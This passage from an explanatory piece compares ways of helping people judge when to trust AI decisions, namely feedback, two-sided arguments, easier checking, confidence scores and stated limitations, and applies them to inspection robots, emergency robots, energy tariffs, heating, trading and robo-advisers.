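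In Ventura and colleagues' raw ratings of individual predictions, the set of cases people saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally. The researchers conclude that the cases mattered far more, but their measure exaggerates the difference. They define calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the program's actual performance on that person's set of cases. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, whatever they saw, and the program was right 60% of the time on one set and 70% on another, the distances would be 10 points and zero. That difference would come entirely from the cases, although nobody had responded to them.

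The warning also didn't help participants much in deciding which predictions to doubt, because someone looking at a single photograph can't tell whether rotating it would change the result. The explanation for the camouflage aid's errors had the same weakness. A warning about a limitation is more useful if people can see when it applies, for example "This program is unreliable on moles under a plaster or tattoo."

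### What each remedy requires of the user

These remedies require different things of users, so the best one depends on what users can see and how soon they learn whether the decision was right.

| Remedy | What the user must be able to do | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Compare many decisions with the right answers | Errors are rare, or outcomes depend heavily on luck |
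| Arguments for and against | Judge which argument is stronger | The user doesn't know the subject |
| Cheaper checking | Look at the evidence and confirm the answer | The evidence confirms only the stated reason |
| Confidence score | Act differently when the score is low | The system is confident and wrong |
| Stated limitations | Recognise when a limitation applies | The limitation is too general or the user can't see it |

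For a robot that inspects a substation, the obvious choice is to make its messages easy to check. The fact in dispute is usually visible, so the robot can send a photograph with the message about the cable drum, and the operator can check it without knowing anything about the robot's software. A confidence score would help with blurred photographs and with faults that a camera can't show. Errors are too rare for operators to learn much from feedback on the job, but the company could let them practise on old messages, including many wrong ones, and tell them the answer each time.

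An emergency robot needs a different kind of explanation, because people in a smoke-filled corridor have no time to compare arguments or study a picture. A warning about the robot's limits might work if it is short and tells people what to do, such as "I can't detect smoke. Follow the exit signs." Nobody has shown that people would obey such a warning, and the Georgia Tech result gives reason to doubt that they would.

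Home energy tariffs are well suited to feedback because a program can calculate by the next day what each option would have cost. It could put the result in the same message as the reason: "Chose the evening tariff because you usually wash on Tuesdays. Yesterday's choice cost 20p more than the cheapest." This combines an explanation with the correct answer, as in the studies where pairs of people and AIs did best. People soon stopped visiting the British tariff program's website, so a program should send users the comparison directly.

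Heating has no single right answer, so feedback is less useful there. Stating a limitation would work better, because householders can easily see when it applies. If the thermostat's message had included a note that the system did not account for the weather or cooking, the woman who came home to an overheated house would have known when to turn it down. Grid operators can already simulate a proposed action quickly, so they would benefit most from an easier way to check the forecast behind it.

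Trading is the hardest case, because people who get feedback on single trades could learn to abandon a sound program after a bad week. A firm can learn more by pooling many trades. It would need about 200 trades made with 60% confidence to have a good chance of telling whether they succeed 60% of the time rather than 50%. An active program produces that many quickly. The firm should do this check itself and show its traders only confidence scores that have passed. A private investor who makes a few decisions a year would have too few trades to do the check.

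Professional traders could also use stated limitations, such as a warning that the program has never operated during a sharp fall in the market, because they can recognise such a fall when it starts. Two-sided arguments may also help them, since they know enough to weigh both sides. The case for giving novices either of these is weaker. Hearing the drawbacks of a portfolio might have made the employees choosing pensions hesitate, but they still wouldn't have known how much risk to take. A novice can more easily check what an adviser has assumed about her. Before recommending a plan, a robo-adviser could state its assumptions that she won't need the money for ten years and could bear to lose a fifth of it, and ask her to correct anything that is wrong.
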